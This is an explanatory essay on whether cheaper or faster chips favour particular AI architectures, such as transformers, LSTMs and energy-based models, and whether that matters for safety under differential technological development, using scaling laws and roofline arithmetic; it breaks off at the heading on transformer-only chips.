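# Does cheaper or faster AI hardware favour some AI architectures over others, and does that matter for safety?

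## What the question asks, and the concepts it needs

### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up some technologies and slowing down others, so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because many independent powers could develop it and nobody can watch them all. But people can still change how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards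 of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

The practice predates the term. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests the Mohists as a possible early example. They were a school of thought in China's Warring States era that spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restates the idea in terms of relative timing and adds low-risk substitutes to the technologies worth advancing. Its example is low-emission energy, which replaces coal rather than defending people against its harms. The case for using hardware to favour one AI architecture (the computational design of a model, as distinct from its training data, its size and the chip it runs on) rests mostly on the hope that a safer design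 will likewise replace a more dangerous one. That happens only if developers slow down their building of the dangerous design.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and information technology in general on his list of technologies to promote. He wrote that superintelligence has its own dangers, but that people will have to face them eventually, and getting it early would help against other risks such as nanotechnology. By that list, faster chips count as protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on it as differential technological development. He also gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but may make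 its owner more willing to strike first. He concludes that independent and diverse assessors need to regularly re-evaluate any such classification. A chip is at least as hard to classify as a missile shield, because its effect on safety depends on what people compute with it.

### Three kinds of hardware progress

The phrase "cheaper or faster hardware" covers three different changes.

*The same chips get cheaper.* This can happen when factories produce fewer defective chips or competition cuts the seller's margin. The chips themselves don't change, so every program runs exactly as before. If the price halves, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets twice as much computing, whichever architecture it uses. Some architectures may still benefit more than others, because some methods improve more when they get more compute.

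A chip does arithmetic, moves numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, and exchanges data with other chips. Engineers can improve any one of these without improving the others. Suppose one program spends 80 per cent of its running time on arithmetic and 20 per cent waiting for memory, and another does the reverse. Doubling the speed of arithmetic makes the first program about 1.67 times as fast, but the second only about 1.11 times as fast.

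*Chips compute in a new way.* The physics of the device performs an operation that ordinary chips simulate with many arithmetic steps. The most important example for energy-based models is the sampling chip, which uses electrical noise to draw random samples. Such a chip could be far faster than an ordinary chip at this operation and of little use for anything else.

Hardware progress is selective when it helps one architecture more than its rivals. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective. Hardware progress that helps every architecture in equal proportion is neutral in a similar way, though it still brings all of them sooner.

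This gives two questions, and their order matters. Is hardware progress selective? If it is, is the architecture it favours safer? If hardware progress is not selective, the relative safety of two architectures may still guide research funding, but it gives no reason to promote one chip over another. If it is selective but favours a design that is no safer, promoting that hardware brings AI sooner without making it safer. Even if both answers are yes, a chip that helps the safer design a great deal may also help the dangerous one a little, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefit.

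### What a transformer does

The transformer is the architecture behind most large language models. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every position in the text with other positions (in most language models, only the earlier ones). It weights those positions by how well they match and mixes in information from them in proportion to the weights. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", attention can link "was" to "dog" across the words in between. Another operation then transforms each position separately. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and during training a chip can process every position of a text at once.

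After the last layer, the network gives a score to each token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. A model that produces a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, is autoregressive. *NRGPT* (2025) describes the GPT family of autoregressive transformers as the most popular design for language modelling.

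### What an energy-based model does

An energy-based model gives each possible answer a single number, its energy. Good answers get low energies and bad answers get high ones. To convert energies into probabilities, the standard formula is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here x is one complete candidate, such as a whole sentence or a whole image. E(x) is its energy, which a neural network computes. The function exp raises e to the power in the brackets, and the minus sign ensures that a lower energy means a higher probability. Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible candidate, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. (Where candidates vary continuously, as images can, an integral replaces the sum.)

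A toy case with only three candidates shows the formula at work. The question is the capital of Australia, and the energies are invented.

| Candidate | Energy E(x) | exp(−E(x)) | Probability p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.368 | 0.71 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.135 | 0.26 |
| Melbourne | 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Z is the sum of the third column, about 0.52. Adding 10 to all three energies would change Z but not the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between energies.

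An advantage of this design is that almost any network can supply the energy, because energies don't have to add up to a fixed total, as Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. An autoregressive model, by contrast, must break its probability into a product of conditional probabilities. Energies can also be combined. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe a robot planner that adds one energy for plausible movements, another for reaching the destination and another for avoiding obstacles, without training a new predictor for each combination. The drawback, in their account, is "much more expensive inference", where inference means getting an answer out of a trained model.

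The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate in autoregressive models. If each token independently goes wrong with probability ε, and the model can never recover, then a sequence of T tokens comes out right with probability (1 − ε)^T. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens. A model that scores whole sequences does not commit to one token at a time. Miranda (2026), in the draft blog post *Why Energy-Based Models?*, accepts the algebra but treats the argument as a motivation rather than a theorem, because real errors are not independent and can sometimes be corrected.

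### Ten tokens, two bills

Both families divide by a sum, but they sum over different things. According to Miranda, one family spreads the computation over many small steps, while the other does it all at once.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer ten tokens long, an autoregressive model normalises over 50,000 options at each of the ten positions, or 500,000 terms in all. An energy-based model that scores whole answers has to sum over every possible ten-token answer, which is 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷ terms. At a billion billion terms a second, that sum would take more than 200 billion times the age of the universe.

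The gap is even larger when measured in network runs instead of terms. One run of an autoregressive network yields all 50,000 scores for a position, so the whole answer takes ten runs. A general energy function must be run once for each possible complete answer, so the full sum would take about 10⁴⁷ runs. No plausible improvement in chips could close that gap, and in practice nobody computes the sum. An energy-based model's load on a chip comes from the methods used to avoid computing the sum.

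### How energy-based models avoid the sum

One way is sampling, which means drawing answers at random with frequencies that roughly match their probabilities. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Dai and Du present as the general recipe, starts from any candidate and proposes a change to it. In the simplest version, where a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the program always accepts a change that lowers the energy. It accepts a change that raises the energy by d with probability exp(−d). In the toy case, a move from Canberra to Sydney raises the energy by 1, so the program accepts it about 37 per cent of the time. Z cancels because it appears in both of the probabilities being compared. After enough steps, the program visits each candidate in proportion to its probability.

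Other samplers change how the program picks the next candidate. Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time, given the current values of the rest, and suits networks of simple on-off units. Langevin dynamics is for candidates that can vary smoothly. It moves each candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, and adds a little random noise:

next x = x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ξ

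In this formula η is the step size, ∇E(x) is the slope of the energy at x, and ξ is fresh random noise.

Descent leaves out the noise and only moves downhill. It returns one low-energy answer without probabilities, which is enough when the user wants only the best answer. For a given question, the normalising constant Z is the same for every candidate, so a lower energy always means a higher probability. But the search can stop in a shallow dip when there is a deeper one elsewhere.

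Langevin dynamics and descent are both hard to apply to text, because there are no intermediate points between "cat" and "dog". *OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by searching over a hidden list of numbers. The model starts with a random list, adjusts it to lower its energy given the text so far, and then uses the result to predict the next token in the ordinary way.

Training can also require sampling. Song and Kingma derive the standard rule, in which each update lowers the energy of a real example and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. Drawing those samples requires a separate chain. Running each chain to convergence takes a lot of computation, but stopping it early can make the model learn the data distribution inaccurately. Methods such as score matching, which fits the slope of the energy rather than the probabilities, train without running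 chains.

Training an autoregressive transformer requires very large matrix multiplications, which a chip can do in parallel. An energy-based model that relies on sampling requires a long chain of steps, each of which can start only when the previous one finishes, and a steady supply of random numbers. Faster arithmetic shortens each step, but the steps still have to run in order. A chip that drew good samples directly would reduce the need for the chain.

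### Where the two families overlap

A model can be both a transformer and an energy-based model, because "transformer" names a network design, while "energy-based" describes what the network's output means and how a program gets an answer from it. As Miranda points out, a full transformer can serve as the energy function. *OpenEBFM* puts an energy output and a token output on one shared transformer, and *NRGPT* cites an earlier design, the Energy Transformer, that is both.

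In the widest sense, even ordinary language models are energy-based. Dai and Du count autoregressive models as energy-based because the negative logarithms of their step-by-step probabilities add up to an energy for the whole sequence. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) likewise treats next-token prediction as a local energy-based model, normalised separately at each step. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether hardware favours energy-based models over autoregressive ones, because the first family includes the second. The useful contrast is the narrower one between autoregressive transformers and models that answer by sampling or searching for low-energy candidates.

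Even within the narrower group, the computing load varies a good deal. Pu and colleagues use a single downhill step in pre-training and leave out the random noise because training was more stable without it. Nearly all the remaining computation is a transformer's matrix arithmetic, so a chip made for fast random sampling would be of little use for their model, even though it is energy-based.

### The views in dispute

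Some people think cheaper compute most helps the architecture that gains most from scale. Others think existing chips, and the software written for them, suit transformers so well that other architectures will stay behind whatever their merits. Supporters of sampling chips expect these new devices to give energy-based models the advantage instead. A further view is that faster hardware makes AI less safe whichever architecture it favours, because it brings powerful systems sooner. Much of the disagreement is about whether a chip keeps favouring the architecture it was built for, whether energy-based models would be safer, and how to weigh the benefit of favouring a safer architecture against the harm of powerful systems arriving sooner.

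## The view that cheaper compute favours whatever gains most from scale

The simplest way for hardware to favour an architecture is for existing kinds of chip to get cheaper. If some architectures improve faster than others as their training compute grows, they will gain more from cheaper chips.

### The mathematics of a growing advantage

A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part falls as developers use more compute in training, and researchers usually find that it roughly follows a power law:

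L = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the avoidable loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The constants a and α differ between architectures, and researchers estimate them from training runs. Extra compute reduces the loss by a larger proportion when the exponent α is higher. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 21 per cent if α is 0.1, but by only about 11 per cent if α is 0.05.

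Suppose a laboratory trains a newer architecture, B, with compute C. Its loss is a_B · C^(−α_B). To match it, an older architecture, A, needs some other amount of compute, C′, such that a_A · C′^(−α_A) = a_B · C^(−α_B). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain of B over A, which is how many times more compute the older architecture needs to reach the same loss:

C′/C = (a_A/a_B)^(1/α_A) · C^(α_B/α_A − 1)

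Only the last factor depends on C. If the two exponents are equal, that factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if B needs a third of A's compute, it would still need a third at a laboratory with a hundred times more compute. Cheaper chips then improve both architectures without favouring either. If α_B is larger than α_A, the gain rises with compute for as long as the power laws hold, and B is a scale-dependent improvement on A.

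A larger exponent can also reverse a ranking. B may have the higher loss on a small budget and still overtake A once compute passes

C* = (a_B/a_A)^(1/(α_B − α_A))

A laboratory does better with A if it can afford less than C*, and with B if it can afford more. Some improvements lose their value as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a review of the evidence on this subject, mentions a paper on filtering poor text out of training data. According to that paper, filtering helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter.

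C is the total amount of training compute, so a laboratory moves the same distance along the curve whether it spends ten times as much on chips or the price of its chips falls to a tenth.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

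They first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older or rival versions, measuring how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes made little difference, but moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the network during training, cut it by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44. The gains also overlapped. Four post-2017 changes to the transformer would have produced a combined gain of 3.55 if their separate gains had multiplied, but the actual gain was only 1.33.

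The team then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. As compute grew, a transformer with the four newer components and one without them improved at almost the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

This small difference in exponents compounds. To bring the avoidable loss down from 3.4 to 2.5, the exponents imply that the transformer needs about 27 times as much compute and the LSTM about 98 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6. This agrees with the growth in the gap that Gundlach and colleagues report, from 7.9× at the higher loss to 29× at the lower one.

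These numbers come from a 2026 revision of the paper. Forethought used the first version, in which the transformer's advantage is about 6× at 10¹⁵ operations and 28× at 10¹⁷. The first version extrapolates to 91× at the compute in use when the transformer appeared in 2017, and the revision lowers this to 77×.

Increasing compute a hundredfold, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, raises the advantage by a factor of about 4.7. That implies an exponent of about 0.33 on compute, so a thousandfold increase would raise the advantage about tenfold. The revised exponents give a similar answer, which depends somewhat on which architecture's compute is used as the starting point. The formula above uses the newer architecture's compute, while the paper uses the older one's, which makes the exponent 1 − α_A/α_B.

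| Basis of the estimate | Exponent on compute | Growth in the advantage from 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| First version, two points | 0.33 | about 10× |
| Revised version, starting from the transformer's compute | 0.39 | about 15× |
| Revised version, starting from the LSTM's compute | 0.28 | about 7× |

If compute became a thousand times cheaper and laboratories kept spending the same amount, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would therefore grow about tenfold. This extrapolates from small models and assumes that both power laws continue to hold. A thousandfold increase in compute is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which would amount to a thousandfold increase in about five years. That growth reflects bigger budgets as well as better chips.

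### How much of past progress depended on growing compute

In the first version of the paper, algorithmic gains over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025 come to a factor of 21,400, given how much compute actually grew. Forethought estimates that the factor would have been only 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. The fixed-compute figure is uncertain, because the first version of the paper also gives a gain of only 20× at 10¹⁸ operations. But on either figure, most of the apparent algorithmic progress occurred only because laboratories trained with more and more compute.

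The revision gives a smaller total of 3,360× at 2023 levels of compute. This is the product of 352× from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7× from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, and about 2.6× from everything else. The total is very uncertain, ranging from 485× to 35,860× in the sensitivity checks.

Economists who model AI progress have begun to take this into account. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by the amount of compute, which assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative in which compute and algorithms are complements, so a laboratory without enough training compute to use a better algorithm gains nothing from it.

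*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, which is too strong. The largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues used very roughly 10¹⁷ operations, while their figure for 2023 is 1.3 × 10²², about a hundred thousand times more. Nobody trained an LSTM at that scale to check. The team found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM's curve. They used a plain single-layer design and left out later variants such as xLSTM. Earlier studies also disagree about whether architecture affects scaling. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scale better than LSTMs at modelling speech, but others found that changing the architecture hardly affects the scaling exponent.

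All these figures are also limited to loss in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably also works better at larger scales, partly because a model has to solve some of the problems before it can be rewarded. But it knows of no study that measures how the gain changes with compute.

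The choice of comparison matters even more when predicting which architecture cheap compute will favour next. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers, each using an improvement worth a constant factor of two. Algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. So the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is good evidence that cheap compute can favour one architecture over another, but it isn't evidence of whether the transformer will gain or lose ground against its present rivals.

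### Mixture-of-experts models

The mixture-of-experts model, a variant of the transformer, may be a scale-dependent improvement. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. An ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, is called dense.

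Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design, because it is hard to implement and measure at small scales. They used other people's comparisons to estimate that it improves training efficiency by 2× or less, and they treated that gain as constant across scales. Forethought thinks this is too low. It cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7× over dense models at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰. These estimates are inconsistent in size, since the larger gain comes at a hundredth of the compute, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute. The revised MIT paper also allows that recent methods for increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent.

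If the gain does grow, cheap compute has been moving developers from one kind of transformer to another, rather than to a different family of models. A shortage of compute can also encourage a laboratory to adopt an efficient architecture. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips because of export controls. DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts in its V3 model, and the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips.

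### Whether scale-dependent designs are harder to discover

Cheap compute might also affect which architectures researchers find. In the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Josephson describes a study by his team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team divided algorithmic advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only, or mainly, with a lot of compute. In tests on a model of 165 million parameters, three advances of the first kind gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. The team put the transformer in the second group, and estimates of its gain in existing literature range from 10× to 50×. Josephson concludes that the most valuable advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

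If so, cheap compute would both increase the advantage of scale-dependent architectures and make it more likely that somebody notices it. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly overlook it.

Readers commenting on a cross-posted copy of Josephson's article pointed out that the experiments in the Chicago study do little to support the conclusion. Only one of the advances the team tested, multi-query attention, was supposed to depend on scale. It saves memory when a trained model is producing text, but the team measured its effect on training loss, which it was never meant to improve. One commenter added that the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were all first shown to work in small experiments of about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly an hour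 on one modern chip. The study did not examine whether researchers can predict large-scale results from small runs, which is what matters on this argument.

The objection is convincing for the transformer, which already had a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ operations, so nobody needed cheap compute to see that it was promising. Josephson, replying to a similar point from the researcher Tom Davidson, says that what leading laboratories now call a small experiment would have been a large one a few years ago. The objection is less convincing for an architecture that does worse than its rivals in small experiments and overtakes them only at larger scales. Researchers would have to trust an extrapolation to keep working on it, and cheaper compute would let them check the extrapolation sooner.

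### Whether energy-based models could gain next

Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily favour energy-based models that sample or search, even though they need more compute per answer. A model that needs five times as much compute as its rival still needs five times as much when chips get cheaper. People may mind the difference less once both models are cheap to run, but the energy-based model closes the gap only if it improves faster with scale.

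In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) claim to have built a model that scales well. It is a transformer that takes in the text so far and a guess about the next token, and assigns the pair a number called an energy. The guess is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because probabilities can vary smoothly, the model can start from a random guess and improve it by gradient descent on the energy. Training compares the final guess with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network so that future searches end closer to the right answer.

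Each step of the descent runs the network once to get the energy, then calculates backwards to find the slope. By the usual rule of thumb, the backward calculation takes about as much compute as the run, so a three-step search would take roughly six times as much as the single run that an ordinary transformer needs. Training needs still more, because the program has to work backwards through the entire search, which means calculating slopes of slopes. Gladstone and colleagues use a method whose compute grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but they list the extra compute needed for both training and use among the design's limitations.

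"Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers" compares Energy-Based Transformers of up to 800 million parameters with a standard modern recipe known as Transformer++. It reports a scaling rate up to 35 per cent higher for the Energy-Based Transformers, meaning that their loss falls faster as some quantity increases. For text, their lead is large when that quantity is the amount of training data or the batch size (the number of examples used for each update). The paper describes the lead as slight when the quantity is the number of parameters or the total number of operations. Only the comparison by total operations shows what cheaper compute would do, because it includes the operations used in the extra steps these models take.

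When a model starts behind, it needs far less extra compute to catch up if its scaling exponent is 35 per cent larger than if it is only slightly larger. Suppose an ordinary transformer has the exponent of 0.093 from the MIT study, and an energy-based rival has a loss 5 per cent higher at the same compute (a figure invented for illustration). If the rival's exponent is 35 per cent larger, it catches up after about 4.5 times more compute. If its exponent is only 5 per cent larger, it needs about 36,000 times more. Small errors in measuring a slight lead in the exponent could therefore change the estimate of when the rival catches up by many years, or change whether it catches up at all.

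The scaling curves come from the designers' own training runs. The designers expect Energy-Based Transformers to do much better than the standard recipe with models and datasets a thousand times larger, which is well beyond anything they trained. A stronger test would be for another team to train both designs at several billion parameters and compare them after the same number of operations. The new design also adds settings, such as step size and the number of steps, and Gladstone and colleagues found that poor choices often made training unstable. An outside team would have to tune both designs with equal care, a difficulty that also affects the LSTM comparison.

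The lead in data efficiency could still matter. Cheaper chips do not create more text, so laboratories may run short of good training data before they run short of compute. It would then make sense to spend more compute on each token, and a design that learns more from the same text would have an advantage even if it used many more operations. This is probably the best reason to think that cheap ordinary compute will help energy-based models. The argument depends on how much text laboratories can obtain or generate, and on whether transformers can use extra compute equally well, for example by training on the same text several times. The team's video experiments are closer to this situation, because the dataset was small and the models went through it repeatedly. The Energy-Based Transformers began with a higher loss than the standard recipe, but improved more than 33 per cent faster as the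 models grew.

Cheap compute also lets a trained model work longer on each answer. Gladstone and colleagues report that extra steps, together with choosing the lowest-energy guess out of several, improved their model's predictions on unfamiliar text by up to 29 per cent. The benefit of choosing among guesses also grew with training, from 4–8 per cent to 10–14 per cent. The standard transformer did not improve, because it runs once per token and cannot use more compute on that token. In normal use, however, transformers turn extra compute into better answers mainly by writing out intermediate reasoning first. The models in this experiment were too small to benefit from that, so the comparison left it out.

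## The view that existing chips keep transformers ahead

The comparisons between LSTMs and transformers count every operation equally. On a real chip, an operation inside a large matrix multiplication can take far less time than the same operation on its own. An architecture can therefore fall behind another that needs just as many operations, because its operations suit the chip less well. Some people think this is largely why transformers are ahead. Transformers suit the chips that laboratories already own, and chip companies then design the next generation to suit transformers.

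### Hooker's argument

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this idea its name. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837. Nobody built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to test them.

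Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. She blames much of the delay on CPUs, the general-purpose processors of the time, which fetched data through a single narrow channel and multiplied matrices very slowly. Most of the special AI machines of the period were no better, because their designers had built them for the logic languages Lisp and Prolog. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to pick out cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

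Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, may be a more recent example of an architecture held back by existing chips. They were meant to fix known weaknesses of standard image networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, who report that capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips.

Hooker predicted that specialised chips would make the gains from computing "even more uneven" between research directions. A new chip cost $30–80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Companies therefore designed chips for calculations that profitable products already relied on. Each generation makes those calculations faster, so a researcher with an unusual idea has to compete against a baseline that keeps improving.

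### The roofline rule

Engineers use the roofline rule to estimate how well a program suits a chip:

usable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A chip's peak speed is how many calculations it can do per second, and its memory bandwidth is how many bytes it can fetch per second. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations it does for each byte it moves from memory. A program with low intensity spends most of its time waiting for data.

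Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* reports that Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went into production in 2026, has a peak speed of 50 million billion operations a second on four-bit numbers. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) gives its memory bandwidth as up to 22 trillion bytes a second. Both are the manufacturer's figures. At those rates, a program has to do about 2,270 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to reach the peak speed. A program that does 227 operations per byte reaches at most a tenth of the peak, and it would run no faster on a chip with twice the peak speed and the same memory bandwidth.

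Most of a language model's work is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters, also called weights. A four-bit weight takes half a byte. For each position in the text, the chip uses the weight for one multiplication and one addition, which makes four operations per byte. If the chip fetches the weight once and applies it to many positions, the operations per byte rise in proportion. Rubin would reach its peak computing speed at about 570 positions.

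### Training in parallel, generating one token at a time

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, can't process position 500 of a text until it has the running summary from position 499. If a lab trains on 64 texts at once, the part of the network that updates the summary can apply each weight to only 64 positions per step. A transformer has all the training text in advance and doesn't need a summary from the previous position, so it can apply each weight to every position of all 64 texts at once.

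A transformer loses this advantage when it generates text. It has to produce tokens one at a time, so for a single user the chip reads all the weights for each token. The table applies the roofline rule to Rubin, counting only weight traffic and assuming all weights are four-bit.

| Task | Positions per reading of the weights | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
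| Training a transformer on 64 texts of 2,048 tokens | 131,072 | far above 2,270 | 100% |
| Training a recurrent network on the same texts | 64 | 256 | 11% |
| Transformer generating text for 64 users | 64 | 256 | 11% |
| Transformer generating text for one user | 1 | 4 | 0.2% |

A recurrent network can exceed these limits if its weights are few enough to stay on the chip between steps, or if the laboratory trains on more texts at once. But the table shows that a transformer generating text has much the same problem as a recurrent network in training. For a model with 70 billion weights, Rubin's arithmetic units could in principle handle about 357,000 tokens a second. But its memory can deliver all the weights only about 630 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 630 tokens a second.

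Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together and by mixing the processing of new prompts with the generation of tokens. A transformer can read all the tokens in a prompt in parallel. *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI* (2024), by the chip start-up Etched, gives the example of a batch containing a 2,048-token prompt and one new token for each of 127 other conversations. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this batch requires 304 trillion operations and moves 212 billion bytes of data, or about 1,430 operations per byte. Etched calculates that Nvidia's H200, an older GPU, would need about seven times its peak computing speed to use data as fast as its memory can supply it, so arithmetic limits this mix of work.

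The answer depends on the mix of prompt and generated text, and Etched was selling a chip with a lot of arithmetic capacity. Without the prompt, the same 127 conversations need only about 84 operations per byte, and the H200 could reach about 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed. Models that write out long chains of reasoning shift the mix towards generated text.

A transformer keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, which the chip has to read again for every new token, so adding users also doesn't reduce the cache reading per conversation. In Etched's example, the caches make up 72 of the 212 billion bytes. At the same number of bytes per token, a single conversation of 100,000 tokens would need a cache of about 26 billion bytes.

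### Architectures designed around the chip

Researchers who want to replace the transformer, or parts of it, now usually start from what GPUs do well. State-space models, such as Mamba, keep a running summary like an LSTM, but update it by a simpler rule:

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t

Here h_t is the summary after token t, and a_t and b_t depend on that token but not on the earlier summary. Two steps therefore merge into one of the same form:

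h_2 = (a_2 · a_1) · h_0 + (a_2 · b_1 + b_2)

A state-space model can train in parallel like a transformer because a program can merge its neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 2,048 tokens takes 11 rounds of merging instead of 2,048 steps. An LSTM can't use this shortcut because it passes its summary of the earlier text through a nonlinear function at every step, which prevents merging. When a state-space model generates text, it reads a fixed-size summary instead of the growing cache that a transformer reads.

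Linear attention modifies the transformer to produce a very similar design. It drops the exponential from the attention formula, so the program can add up the contributions of earlier positions in one running table. In both designs, a summary of fixed size can lose details from a long text. Hybrid models therefore keep ordinary attention in some layers and use the design that needs less computation in the rest.

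Sparse attention keeps the cache but reads only part of it for each new token. Picking out the most relevant earlier tokens wherever they are would be slow, because chips fetch scattered data slowly. Versions designed for the hardware instead pick whole blocks of neighbouring tokens, which makes access faster but means reading some tokens they don't need.

Text diffusion models start with a blank or scrambled answer and revise many positions at once over several passes, instead of generating text in order. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) names text diffusion as an approach that might turn out better in the long run, but that researchers might neglect because it has no efficient hardware. The roofline rule suggests that existing chips suit it in some situations and not in others. Suppose such a model writes a 256-token answer in 32 passes. It reads its weights 32 times, where an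 autoregressive model of the same size reads them 256 times, but it does 32 times as much arithmetic. For one user on a Rubin chip, memory limits the speed of both models, so the diffusion model could be about eight times as fast. For a company that already keeps its chips' arithmetic units busy with hundreds of users, the diffusion model would cost about 32 times as much. Chips whose arithmetic improves faster than their memory would therefore favour text diffusion when serving one user, even though nobody designed them for it.

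The same reasoning applies to energy-based models. When Gladstone and colleagues train their Energy-Based Transformer, each search step processes every position of the text at once, which keeps the chip busy. The model needs more operations than an ordinary transformer, but they run at full speed. When the trained model answers a single user, the chip can read the weights once for several guesses, so the extra guesses take little extra time, but it must read the weights again for each further search step. Existing chips are much worse for models that resample on-off units one at a time, because each update involves little arithmetic and may have to wait for the one before it.

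Some researchers are trying to replace matrix multiplication but still design for GPUs. *Changing Base Without Losing Pace* (2025), which has an Nvidia co-author, looks for an operation that is faster than matrix multiplication on a GPU and has at least as many trainable parameters. It sets aside approximate methods that would need new hardware. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the transformer won because it turns all computation into matrix multiplication, which hides how inefficiently it learns from examples, but the paper offers no measurement to support this. The alternative it proposes trains as a standard convolutional network, which GPUs have handled well for over a decade.

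### Chips built only for transformers

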